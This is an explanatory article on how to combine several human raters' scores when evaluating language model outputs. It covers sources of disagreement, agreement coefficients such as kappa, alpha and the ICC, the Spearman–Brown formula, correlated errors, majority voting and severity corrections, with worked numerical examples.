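# Combining several independent human ratings to evaluate language model outputs

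## What a human rating measures and why raters disagree

In human evaluation of a language model, people called raters read and judge the model's outputs. Each item they judge is one output together with the prompt that produced it. Researchers and developers use these judgments to compare models and to check automatic graders against human opinion. Human evaluation matters most for long answers such as summaries, essays and advice, because no answer key covers everything a good one might contain. Two careful raters often give the same item different scores, so a score depends partly on who gave it.

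In a mock Thai bar examination in early 2026, three examiners gave the same answer about a company's liability to outside firms 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes the exam, in which the researchers mixed essays by eight language models with those of 42 law students and practitioners. The three examiners scored the work of five participants, one of them the model Claude 4.6 Opus. The researchers did not tell them that any model had taken part.

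All three examiners had the same question, official solution and grading regulation, and all three accepted the answer's conclusions as correct. The answer's argument followed the substance of the section of law that is decisive in the official solution, but the answer did not cite that section. Examiner A considered the omission disqualifying and put the reasoning in the "unusable" band, worth 0 or 1. B and C considered it a minor flaw in good reasoning, worth 7 or 8. The regulation contains no rule for this situation. An evaluation with only one of these examiners would have recorded either a near-total failure or a comfortable pass, depending on the examiner.

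Most disagreement is milder. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, three people scored the same 300 items. Each pair gave the same score on 46 to 53% of the items and came within one point on 78 to 82%.

### Rating formats

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read and coded 284 conference papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. Raters gave yes/no judgements in 26% of the papers and chose between two outputs in 22%. They used a Likert scale, whose steps have verbal labels such as "poor" or "excellent", in 22% and a plain numeric scale in 21%. They sorted into categories in 13% and ranked several outputs in 3%. Some papers used more than one format.

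The rating format affects which differences between raters are visible. On a yes/no question, two raters who would have scored an answer 6 and 9 out of 10 may both say yes, while two who would have scored it 5 and 6 may disagree if the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls between their scores. A numeric scale records how good each rater thinks the answer is, but it also reflects each rater's habits in using the scale. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), a study of spoken descriptions of video, the Italian rater never gave the maximum five stars, even to descriptions written by people.

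Asking raters to choose between two outputs removes the problem of some raters scoring lower than others, since someone who marks everything low would mark both outputs low. But raters then have to pick one even when they find both equally good. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) treats this as a separate source of variation from inattention and from real differences in how people read the task. It can arise in any format that permits only one answer, because a rater who thinks two options are reasonable may choose either.

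### The parts of a rating

Statisticians commonly write a rating as a sum. The version in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, where the raters are doctors and the items are patients, carries over directly:

rating = overall average + item + rater + (rater × item) + remainder

The item term is how far this item lies above or below the average item. Adding it to the overall average gives the item's true score, which is the average score it would get from all qualified raters following the same instructions. The other three terms are rater noise. The rater term is a person's steady tendency to score lower than others (severity) or higher (leniency). The rater × item term is this person's reaction to this particular item, beyond their general severity or leniency. The remainder covers whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as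 fatigue, a misread sentence or a slip of the mouse.

The Thai scores show how the sum works. Akarajaradwong and colleagues print all three examiners' marks on fifteen answers, and those marks average 5.77. The contested answer averaged 5.33, or 0.43 below that, and Examiner A's marks averaged 4.67, or 1.10 below. We would therefore expect A to give this answer about 4.2, but A gave it 1. The 3.2-point difference must come from A's reaction to this answer or from the occasion. A's general severity explains only about a quarter of the gap between A's mark and the answer's average.

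Even that quarter is generous. Three of the fifteen answers had the same missing citation, and A gave them 1, 1 and 2. On the other twelve, the three examiners averaged 5.50, 6.25 and 6.08, so A was only slightly severe in general. (The average of three examiners is of course a rough stand-in for the true score. Another panel might have contained two people who read the regulation as A did.)

When each person rates each item only once, nobody can separate a rater's usual reaction from chance variation that day. Patterns across items can help, since someone who penalizes the same omission three times is following a rule. The more general method is to repeat some items later and compare each person's two scores. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how alike pairs of model responses were on a five-point scale, and saw some pairs a second time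 after a long delay with the order reversed. The raters were consistent with themselves, as every repeat score came within one point of the original. They agreed much less with each other, with rank correlations of 0.69 for likeness of form and 0.45 for likeness of meaning.

How consistently raters repeat their own ratings depends on the question. The two raters in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* reproduced their own overall quality ratings fairly well, but when they judged whether a description left a gap in the context, their self-agreement fell as low as 0.04, where 0 is chance level.

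Raters disagree both because their preferences differ and because they make mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 randomly drawn disagreements from each of two collections of human preferences. People differed over how long a response should be, how it should be laid out, whether the model should have refused, and which of two refusals was better. For some requests, the choice was a matter of taste. In *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (2026), the most common source of disagreement was tasks that needed mathematical or logical checking. Evaluators sometimes rewarded wrong answers or marked down right ones, and some scores contradicted the evaluator's own written justification. Other disagreements involved responses that broke instructions, including 63 with reasoning in Chinese or Japanese when the task required Arabic only.

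These causes call for different treatment. A slip in checking arithmetic is an error that everyone would want removed. Examiner A's rating of 1 reveals a gap in the instructions. When raters differ because they want different things from a model, the spread in their ratings is information about the item.

### Noise and bias

Averaging several independent ratings reduces the effect of differences between raters, but not of errors they all share. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the distinction with teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, each person firing one shot from the team's rifle. Noise is the scatter among a team's shots, and bias is an error the shots share. One team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye. This bias is predictable, since a sixth shot would probably land in the same area.

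The three authors also divide noise into kinds, which *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies to doctors who outline tumours for radiation treatment. "Level noise" is what this reference calls severity: one doctor regularly draws larger outlines than another. "Pattern noise" is inconsistency over particular cases, and it includes "occasion noise" from passing causes such as time pressure. The kinds add up as squares:

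system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise and pattern noise add as squares, so if level noise is 1 point and pattern noise is 2, the total is the square root of 5, or about 2.24 points. Removing level noise entirely would lower the total only to 2. Correcting for severity therefore helps little when most of the noise comes from raters' reactions to particular items.

In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony stressed that noise means unwanted variability. If two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, but two readers with different tastes in poetry may both be right.

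Answer length is one feature that can produce both bias and noise in ratings. Earlier research found that raters as a group tend to prefer longer responses, and *Diverging Preferences* adds that individual raters frequently disagree about how long they want responses to be. If the purpose of the evaluation is to find the most accurate answer, the shared preference is bias and the individual differences around it are noise. The true score is the average over all qualified raters, so it includes the bias they share and can be wrong even if every one of them is surveyed.

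### Percent agreement and kappa

Comparing raters with each other reveals noise but not bias, and researchers measure that noise in several ways. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same score. On scales with many steps, researchers often also report the share of items on which the two scores were within one point of each other. Raters can agree by luck, which raises both figures. Two raters who flip coins to decide between "good" and "bad" will agree on about half of the items.

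Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

Suppose that two raters judge 100 items, that each calls 90 of them "good", and that they agree on 90.

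| | Rater 2: good | Rater 2: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: good | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater 1: bad | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If two raters each labeled 90 of 100 items "good" at random, both would say "good" on an average of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and both would say "bad" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and raters who actually agree on 90% of the items have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each rater had called half of the items good, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

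Kappa is lower here, even though the raters agreed on nine items out of ten, because each rater found ten bad items and only five were the same. Most of their agreement was on items that almost anyone would have passed, and such agreement adds little to kappa. Skewed ratings lower kappa because they leave few items that can show whether raters see the same differences.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show that kappa depends on the mix of cases, using two veterinarians who decided whether dogs were fit for breeding. The veterinarians agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes and passed nearly all of those, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that about half of the eyes passed and the veterinarians still agreed on 53, kappa rose to 0.77. The researchers warn against comparing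 kappas between studies with different mixes of cases, and call the usual cut-offs for "fair" or "good" agreement somewhat arbitrary. Their warning is particularly relevant to language models because, as models improve, more of their outputs are good, and kappa can fall even though the raters are as careful as before.

Kappa can carry almost no information when raters give nearly every item the same label. *ragR* (2026) describes two annotators who checked 30 statements and disagreed on one. Because one of them had marked every statement as supported, chance agreement was 29/30, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa was 0.

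Some researchers therefore report Gwet's AC1 or AC2, coefficients whose estimates of chance agreement are much less sensitive to skew. These coefficients can make agreement look stronger than it is. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored a model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5. On one quality, they gave the same score only 64% of the time, yet AC2 was 0.93. Their average scores were 4.75 and 4.32, so nearly all the scores were at the top of the scale, where large disagreements are rare.

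A low kappa on skewed data can also reflect a real problem with the ratings. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), raters checked whether models had solved mathematics and reasoning problems. One pair agreed on 84% of 100 shared outputs, with a kappa of 0.38 and an AC1 of 0.82. Another pair agreed on 97% of the same outputs, with a kappa of 0.90. The difference is probably mostly due to one lenient rater, who accepted 12 of 27 control answers that both automatic scorers had marked wrong, while the other two raters accepted 1 of 23 and 0 of 26. Looking at AC1 alone could have hidden this problem, so it is sensible to report percent agreement, kappa and the share of items in each category together.

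### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

The basic form of Cohen's kappa handles two raters and counts every disagreement equally. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works for any number of raters and allows missing ratings, which is useful when each rater sees only some of the items. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In one of its examples, two observers sort ten things into two classes and disagree on four. Chance alone would produce about 4.4 disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 4/4.4, or roughly 0.1, even though the observers agree 60% of the time.

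Alpha can also treat small differences between scores as less serious than large ones. For one set of scores from four observers, Krippendorff gets 0.74 when all differences count equally and 0.85 when differences are weighted by their square. Anyone who reports an alpha should say which rule they used.

A single alpha can also hide which answers the raters disagree about. For the three Thai examiners, alpha was 0.36 over all fifteen answers, which looks like general disagreement, but it was 0.73 without the three answers that lacked the citation. With so few answers, the estimate is very imprecise, and the 95% interval around 0.36 ran from −0.09 to 0.71.

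*Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* splits the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, into shares from the items, the raters and a residual. The intraclass correlation is the items' share of the total. This is also the definition of reliability, or of single-rating reliability when each score comes from one rater. Suppose that real differences between items contribute a variance of 4, differences in rater severity contribute 1, and everything else contributes 3. The intraclass correlation is then 4 / (4 + 1 + 3) = 0.50. If the same raters scored more uniform items, with a variance of only 1, it would drop to 1 / (1 + 1 + 3) = 0.20, much as kappa drops when nearly all items are good.

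That calculation measures absolute agreement. Another version, consistency, leaves severity out of the total and gives 4 / (4 + 3) = 0.57 in the example. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains when each is appropriate. One person scoring everything a point lower hardly affects the ranking of items if the same raters score all of them, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether an item clears a fixed mark.

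Authors also have to say whether the coefficient describes one rater or the average of several. *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, a review of medical guidelines, reports a coefficient of 0.73 for a single reviewer and 0.91 for the average of four.

### Agreement and correctness

None of these coefficients measures whether the raters are right. Two raters who both prefer long responses will agree, and so will two who make the same mistake in checking a proof. Examiners B and C gave similar ratings to the contested Thai answer, which shows that they read the regulation alike but not that A misread it. Testing whether raters are right requires something from outside the panel, such as items with known answers or a specialist with time to check every step.

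Low agreement is also ambiguous. Raters may be careless, but according to *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), the task may also be poorly defined, or the texts may not differ in any way that people reliably notice. The survey adds that pushing for the highest possible agreement may be a mistake, because good language can vary so much.

### How researchers use raters in practice

The survey by Mei and colleagues is a good guide to current practice. It covers 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. The coders counted any mention of a practice, however brief, so the results, if anything, overstate how common good practices are.

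About 23% of the papers do not say how many raters took part. Among those that do, the median is three. Three is also the most common number (32%), followed by two (20%). These figures count the raters in a study, who may divide the items among themselves and so supply only one rating per item. The median number of items is 170, with a range from 10 to 23,040. None of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates beforehand how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

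Of the papers with more than one rater, 51% report a measure of agreement, which is 46% of all the papers. This is probably an improvement, since a 2019 review cited in *Evaluation of Text Generation* found an analysis of agreement in only 18% of 135 papers, though the two samples are not strictly comparable. The choice of measure also makes a large difference. On yes/no questions, the survey's own coders matched the lead authors' consensus 81% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.51.

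Only 82 of the 284 papers explain how they handled disagreement between raters. Of these, 31 took a majority vote, 20 averaged the scores, 14 had the raters reach a consensus, 4 picked one rating and 13 did something else. Readers of the other 202 cannot tell how scores of 1, 7 and 8 for the same item would have affected the results.

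## How averaging independent ratings reduces error

When several people rate the same item independently, some score it too high and others too low, so averaging their scores cancels part of the error. A short calculation shows how much the error shrinks, assuming the raters' errors are unrelated. If their errors are related, the reduction can be much smaller.

### Why the error shrinks

Each rating equals the item's true score plus an error, which contains all the rater noise. Let E be the variance of this error, the same for every rater. The variances of unrelated errors simply add, so the sum of k errors has a variance of k × E. The average is that sum divided by k, and dividing a quantity by k divides its variance by k². This leaves

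error variance of the average = (k × E) / k² = E / k

The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance, so it shrinks more slowly than the variance as raters are added. Averaging four independent ratings halves the typical error, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred ratings.

The contested answer in the Thai bar examination shows that the average of a small panel's scores may still have a large error. The scores of 1, 7 and 8 have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so the typical error of their average is about 3.8 / √3, or 2.2 points, though three scores give only a crude estimate of the spread. The average of 5.3 is a better guess than any one examiner's score, but another three examiners could easily have averaged 3 or 8.

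### The Spearman–Brown formula

How much a given amount of noise matters depends on how much the items really differ. If T is the variance of the true scores, single-rating reliability is R₁ = T / (T + E). Averaging does not change T, because everyone is rating the same items, so the reliability of an average of k ratings is

Rₖ = T / (T + E/k) = kT / (kT + E)

Dividing the top and bottom of the last fraction by T + E turns T into R₁ and E into 1 − R₁:

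Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, in back-to-back articles in the *British Journal of Psychology*. Brown's was *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities*. Psychologists mostly use the formula to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions. Here, raters take the place of the questions.

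Suppose that true scores have a variance of 2 and errors a variance of 3, which makes R₁ equal to 0.40.

| Raters | Error variance | Typical error, in points | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

The second rater raises reliability by 0.17 and the tenth by only 0.01. In the review of medical guidelines, the coefficient was 0.73 for one reviewer and 0.91 for the average of four. The formula gives a similar result for four raters, 0.915, when the coefficient for one is 0.73.

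Textbooks usually derive the Spearman–Brown formula for "parallel" measurements, which are interchangeable and equally noisy. Raters are neither, but *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2024) shows that the requirement can be much weaker. If someone draws a test's questions at random from a large pool, and the errors are uncorrelated, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives as the test gets longer, even if the questions differ a great deal. By the same reasoning, a researcher may use the formula for unequal raters drawn at random from one pool. The formula would overestimate reliability for a team that starts with its two best raters and then adds weaker ones.

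Their theorem describes long tests, but most panels are small. In their simulations of short tests, the formula tended to overestimate reliability when the questions measured several different things. It could well do the same for a panel of three if one person mainly scores accuracy and another mainly scores style.

### How many raters a target requires

Solving the formula for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability:

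k = target × (1 − R₁) / (R₁ × (1 − target))

If a single rater's reliability (R₁) is 0.40, reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes 6 raters, and reaching 0.90 takes 14 (13.5 before rounding up). The higher target needs more than twice as many raters because the ratio of variance from real differences to variance from noise has to rise from 4:1 to 9:1.

The answer depends heavily on R₁:

| Single-rating reliability | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 |
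|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 6 |

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect people's ratings of words, gives similar numbers. It puts the correlation between two people's Likert ratings at 0.2 or more and concludes that 10 to 20 raters are usually enough.

R₁ is unknown until some ratings have been collected, so a careful team estimates it with a pilot. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) used one to plan a study in which crowd workers rated the creativity of drawings by language models on a scale from 1 to 5. The target reliability was at least 0.75. The pilot estimated R₁ at 0.33, which would have required 7 raters per drawing. But the pilot had only 30 drawings, so the number of raters was based on the 95% lower bound on R₁, which was 0.21,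 and each drawing received 12 ratings.

This was a good decision. In the full study of 3,000 drawings, Krippendorff's alpha between individual raters was only 0.25, but the average of 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80. If 0.25 was the true single-rating reliability, the average of 7 ratings would have had a reliability of only 0.70, below the target.

Reliability also limits what human ratings can show about an automatic grader. If a grader reproduced every true score exactly, its expected correlation with the human averages would be only the square root of their reliability, or 0.89 for a reliability of 0.80. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender trained an automatic scorer that correlated at 0.84 with the average creativity ratings of drawings it had not seen in training, which is close to that maximum. With only one rater per drawing, even a perfect scorer would have had an expected correlation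 of about 0.50.

### Severity in comparisons and in absolute scores

So far, E has combined all rater noise into one term. Generalizability theory separates that noise by source. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) cites 1972 work by Cronbach and colleagues as an early statement of the theory, which language-testing researchers have long used to estimate how much scores vary because of raters, tasks and occasions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes the theory's two stages. A "G-study" estimates the variance from each source, and a "D-study" uses those estimates to predict how reliable a planned evaluation would be. Spearman–Brown is a D-study with a single source of error.

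Separating the sources of error matters because rater severity does not always distort comparisons between items. In a crossed design, where every rater scores every item, the panel's average severity shifts every item's score equally, so it cancels when one item's score is subtracted from another's.

The Thai examiners show the difference. On the twelve answers without the missing citation, Examiner A averaged 5.50 and Examiner B 6.25. If A alone had marked one model's essays and B alone another's, the second model would have gained about 0.75 points from the choice of examiner. If both examiners had marked both models, that gap would have affected both models equally, though each model's average would still have depended on who was on the panel.

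Researchers therefore use two coefficients. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* recommends the generalizability coefficient for comparisons and the dependability coefficient, written phi, for judging scores against a fixed standard. Only phi counts severity as error. Take the earlier example with a variance of 4 from items, 1 from severity and 3 from everything else, and let four raters score every item:

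generalizability coefficient = 4 / (4 + 3/4) = 0.84

phi = 4 / (4 + 1/4 + 3/4) = 0.80

With one rater, the two coefficients would be 0.57 and 0.50. Adding raters makes absolute scores more reliable too, because a larger panel is less likely to be severe or lenient overall.

Differences in rater severity cancel out only if the same people score everything being compared. In *PainterBench*, each worker rated 30 of the 3,000 drawings, so the panel of raters varied between drawings. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender therefore counted severity as part of the error when they planned the study.

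Even a crossed design leaves raters' reactions to particular items and systems. For the comparison of systems that all answer the same prompts, Stanford AIMS Lab gives the error variance as

(system × prompt) / number of prompts + (system × rater) / number of raters + remainder / (prompts × raters)

The system × rater term covers raters' consistent preferences for some systems over others. For example, someone who likes short answers may favor a terse model on every prompt. Only adding raters dilutes that preference, however many prompts are used. But more raters don't reduce the system × prompt term (the chapter calls a prompt an "item"), which arises because each system is better at some prompts than at others. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between adding prompts and adding raters.

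### When raters make the same errors

Raters may err together because they saw each other's scores, for example, or learned the same misreading from the same trainer. Let c be the correlation between two raters' errors. A share c of the error variance is then common to the whole panel, and the rest belongs to each rater separately. Averaging reduces only the separate part. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which analyses committees, gives the result:

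error variance of the average = E × (c + (1 − c)/k)

Independent raters would have an error variance of E divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent raters the panel is worth:

effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

At c = 0.2, the formula gives these values:

| Raters on the panel | Worth this many independent raters |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
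| 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 |

If raters have a correlation of c, a panel of any size is at most as informative as 1/c independent raters, which is five here. This limit is low even when the correlation is weak. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1, whose votes are about as informative as those of ten independent people.

*Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants*, a study of hiring for teaching jobs, splits the variance of an applicant's average rating into several parts. The parts due to individual raters and to chance shrink as a school adds raters, but the parts tied to the school do not. Adding raters from one school gives a better estimate of how that school rates an applicant, but it may not help much in predicting how another school would. An AI developer that recruits all its raters from one office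 has much the same problem.

Correlated errors are hard to notice because they make raters agree. If the errors correlate at 0.2 in the earlier example, with a true-score variance of 2 and an error variance of 3, the common part of the error has a variance of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The average of five ratings then has an error variance of 3 × (0.2 + 0.8/5) = 1.08. Its reliability is 2 / 3.08, or 0.65, which is about what three independent raters would achieve.

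But someone who had only these ratings would mistake the raters' shared errors for real differences between items. They would estimate single-rating reliability at (2 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.52 instead of 0.40, and use the Spearman–Brown formula to report 0.84 for the panel of five. Adding more raters of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, but scores from people recruited and trained separately could.

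### Bias that every rater shares

Correlated errors can push one item's score up and another's down. A shared bias pushes in a predictable direction, and averaging leaves all of it in place. If every rater scores a certain kind of answer too high by b points, the average squared error for those answers is

b² + E/k

If raters share a bias of 1 point and their individual errors have a variance of 3, the average squared error is 4 with one rater, 2 with three and 1.3 with ten. It never falls below 1, because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias. Adding raters also narrows the margin of error around the wrong value, so the result looks more trustworthy than it is.

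Reliability measures only consistency, as Stanford AIMS Lab stresses, so an evaluation with a reliability of almost 1 could still reward the wrong answers. The harm from a shared bias depends on the comparison. Scoring everything one point too high does not change the ranking of systems, but overrating long answers gives an advantage to the system that writes at greater length. Changing the design can sometimes turn bias into noise. For example, when raters tend to favor whichever of two responses they see first, the chapter's remedy is to randomize the order. It describes this for model graders, but the method works equally well for people. The preference then helps each system about equally often, and averaging can reduce the remaining noise.

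### Majority votes

Researchers often take a majority vote for yes/no judgments or choices between two outputs, where an average makes little sense. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters are independent, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

Suppose that each rater is right 70% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

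0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three raters are thus right 78% of the time, and the same calculation gives 84% for five and 90% for nine. With two options and random tie-breaking, adding one rater to an odd-numbered group does not improve accuracy. A pair is right exactly as often as one rater, because a coin toss decides when the two disagree, and four raters do no better than three.

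The theorem also implies that when raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. This can happen when an output is misleading, such as a fluent proof with a subtle flaw that most people miss, and adding votes then makes the wrong answer look more certain.

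Real sets of items usually mix both cases. If raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, their overall accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of three is right on only 76% of the items and a majority of five on 79%. With many raters, accuracy levels off at about 80%, because a large group gets nearly all the easy items right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. Predicting how well a majority will do therefore takes more than the raters' average accuracy over all items.

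Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a set of real labels is worth when the labelers' errors are correlated. The study used three collections of short language puzzles, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each puzzle had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. On the same puzzles, nine language models acting as judges were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 votes.

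The human estimate is probably too high. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each puzzle's pool, so the correlation arises only because people miss the majority answer more often on some puzzles than on others. Ten raters who had also influenced one another would provide less information.

### Where the habit of three to five labels comes from

The common practice of collecting three to five labels per item goes back largely to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* by Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008). Expert labels were expensive, and the researchers wanted to know whether labels from untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, could replace them. They chose five language tasks that already had expert labels and collected ten new labels for every item. All 21,690 labels cost $25.82. Each item's ten labels came from ten different accounts, although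 one person could have broken the rules and used several.

In a study by Snow and colleagues, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions, from 0 to 100, and for how positive or negative they were overall. Six experts had rated the same headlines. The researchers averaged the scores of every possible group of workers and measured how well each average correlated with the experts' ratings. Across the seven scales, a single worker's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 on average, and a single expert's scores correlated with those of the other experts at 0.60. The average of four workers reached 0.61, about the same as a single expert, and the average of ten reached 0.69.

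"Four workers equal one expert" hides large differences between the scales:

| Scale | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|
| Anger, disgust, sadness | 2 |
| Positive or negative overall | 5 |
| Joy | 7 |
| Surprise | 9 |
| Fear | more than 10 |

On the tasks with fixed categories, the researchers took a majority vote of the ten labels for each item. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the vote matched the expert label on 89.7% of items. Experts had agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time on that task. When workers decided which of two events came first, the vote matched the expert label on 94% of items. When they chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, the vote differed from the expert label only once, on a passage where nine of the ten workers had correctly rejected the expert label.

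Snow and colleagues also tried weighting each worker's vote by past performance on items with known answers. This raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on the sentence task and by 3.4 on the event-ordering task. A worker who was right less than half the time received a negative weight, so a "yes" from that person counted as evidence for "no". With two options, this makes even Condorcet's voters who are right 40% of the time useful, if someone has identified them.

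The main results fit the Spearman–Brown formula well. Under this formula, averaging k people's ratings should raise their correlation with an outside standard by a factor of √(k / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)), where R₁ is the reliability of a single rating. An R₁ of about 0.32 accounts for the rise from 0.43 with one worker to 0.69 with ten. With the same R₁, the formula predicts 0.62 for four workers, close to the observed 0.61.

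That estimate also shows why four ratings is a poor general rule. Matching one expert was a modest goal, since the experts agreed only moderately with each other. With a single-rating reliability of 0.32, the average of four workers' ratings has a reliability of about 0.65, and reaching 0.80 would take nine workers. The workers were also rating headlines, which take seconds to read. Long answers from a language model give raters far more to disagree about, so a team evaluating them should estimate single-rating reliability on its own items before deciding that three or five ratings are enough.

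## Turning several ratings into one score

The three Thai examiners gave the contested answer 1, 7 and 8, marks with a mean of 5.3 and a median of 7. The final score therefore depends on the rule for combining ratings as well as on the raters. The simplest rules treat all raters alike. More complex methods estimate how each rater behaves and adjust for it, but they require more data and more assumptions.

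### Mean, median and majority vote

The mean gives every rater the same weight and treats the steps of the scale as equal, so the difference between 1 and 2 counts as much as the difference between 7 and 8. One extreme rating can change it a lot. If Examiner A had given 7 instead of 1, the mean would have risen by two points and the median would have stayed at 7.

The median is the middle rating, or the average of the two middle ones when the number of ratings is even. It protects against slips, such as typing 1 for 10, but it discards information. If errors are normally distributed, the median of three ratings is about as precise as the mean of 2.2, and the median of five is about as precise as the mean of 3.5. With two raters, the median equals the mean, so it offers no protection against slips.

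Choosing the median also means treating A's mark as a mistake. If it was one, 7 is the better summary. But if a third of all qualified examiners would read the regulation as A did, the true score is an average that includes their marks, and it is closer to 5.

Majority vote, the usual rule for categories, also gives every rater the same weight. According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), it can do badly when some raters are much more accurate than others. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyze an extreme case in which a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses. With 10 such experts among 100 raters, the majority is wrong on about 15% of yes/no questions.

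On a numeric scale, majority voting also ignores how far apart the ratings are. Ratings of 5, 5 and 4 give the same result as ratings of 5, 5 and 1. The more steps a scale has, the more often no score wins a majority.

### One severe rater and one missing rating

The mean can be misleading when different raters score different items. In this example, raters P, Q and R use a scale from 1 to 10, and R, who scores harshly, has not scored item 3.

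| | P | Q | R | Plain mean | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| Item 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Item 3 | 7 | 7 | – | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| Item 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The plain mean places item 3 above item 2, although P scored them equally and Q preferred item 2. This happens only because R's score lowered item 2's mean and R did not rate item 3. The median does not fix this, since it is 7 for both items.

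Comparing the raters on the items that all three scored gives a correction for severity. On items 1, 2 and 4, P and Q each average 7 and R averages 4, so the panel's average is 6. P and Q are lenient by 1 point and R is severe by 2. Subtracting 1 from each of P's and Q's ratings and adding 2 to each of R's lowers item 3's mean to 6.00, which puts it below item 2. The other three means stay the same, because the corrections cancel when all three people score an item.

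A correction based on only three shared items would be risky in practice, because chance affects the severity estimates too. In the earlier example, severity contributes a variance of 1 and all other rater noise a variance of 3. When two raters score different items, their severities add a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 to the difference between the two scores. Estimating the gap in severity from n shared items and subtracting it removes that error, but adds a new one with a variance of (3 + 3)/n. With three shared items the new variance is also 2, so the correction doesn't reduce the error, but with 30 it is only 0.2.

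### Standardized scores

Some raters differ in how widely they spread their scores as well as in severity. A z-score adjusts for both:

z = (rating − the rater's mean) / the rater's standard deviation

Z-scoring expresses each rating as a distance above or below that rater's own average. In the example, item 2 has an average z-score of 0.24 and item 3 has 0.00, so the order is right again. This works because item 3 is of middling quality, so R's average is about the same without it.

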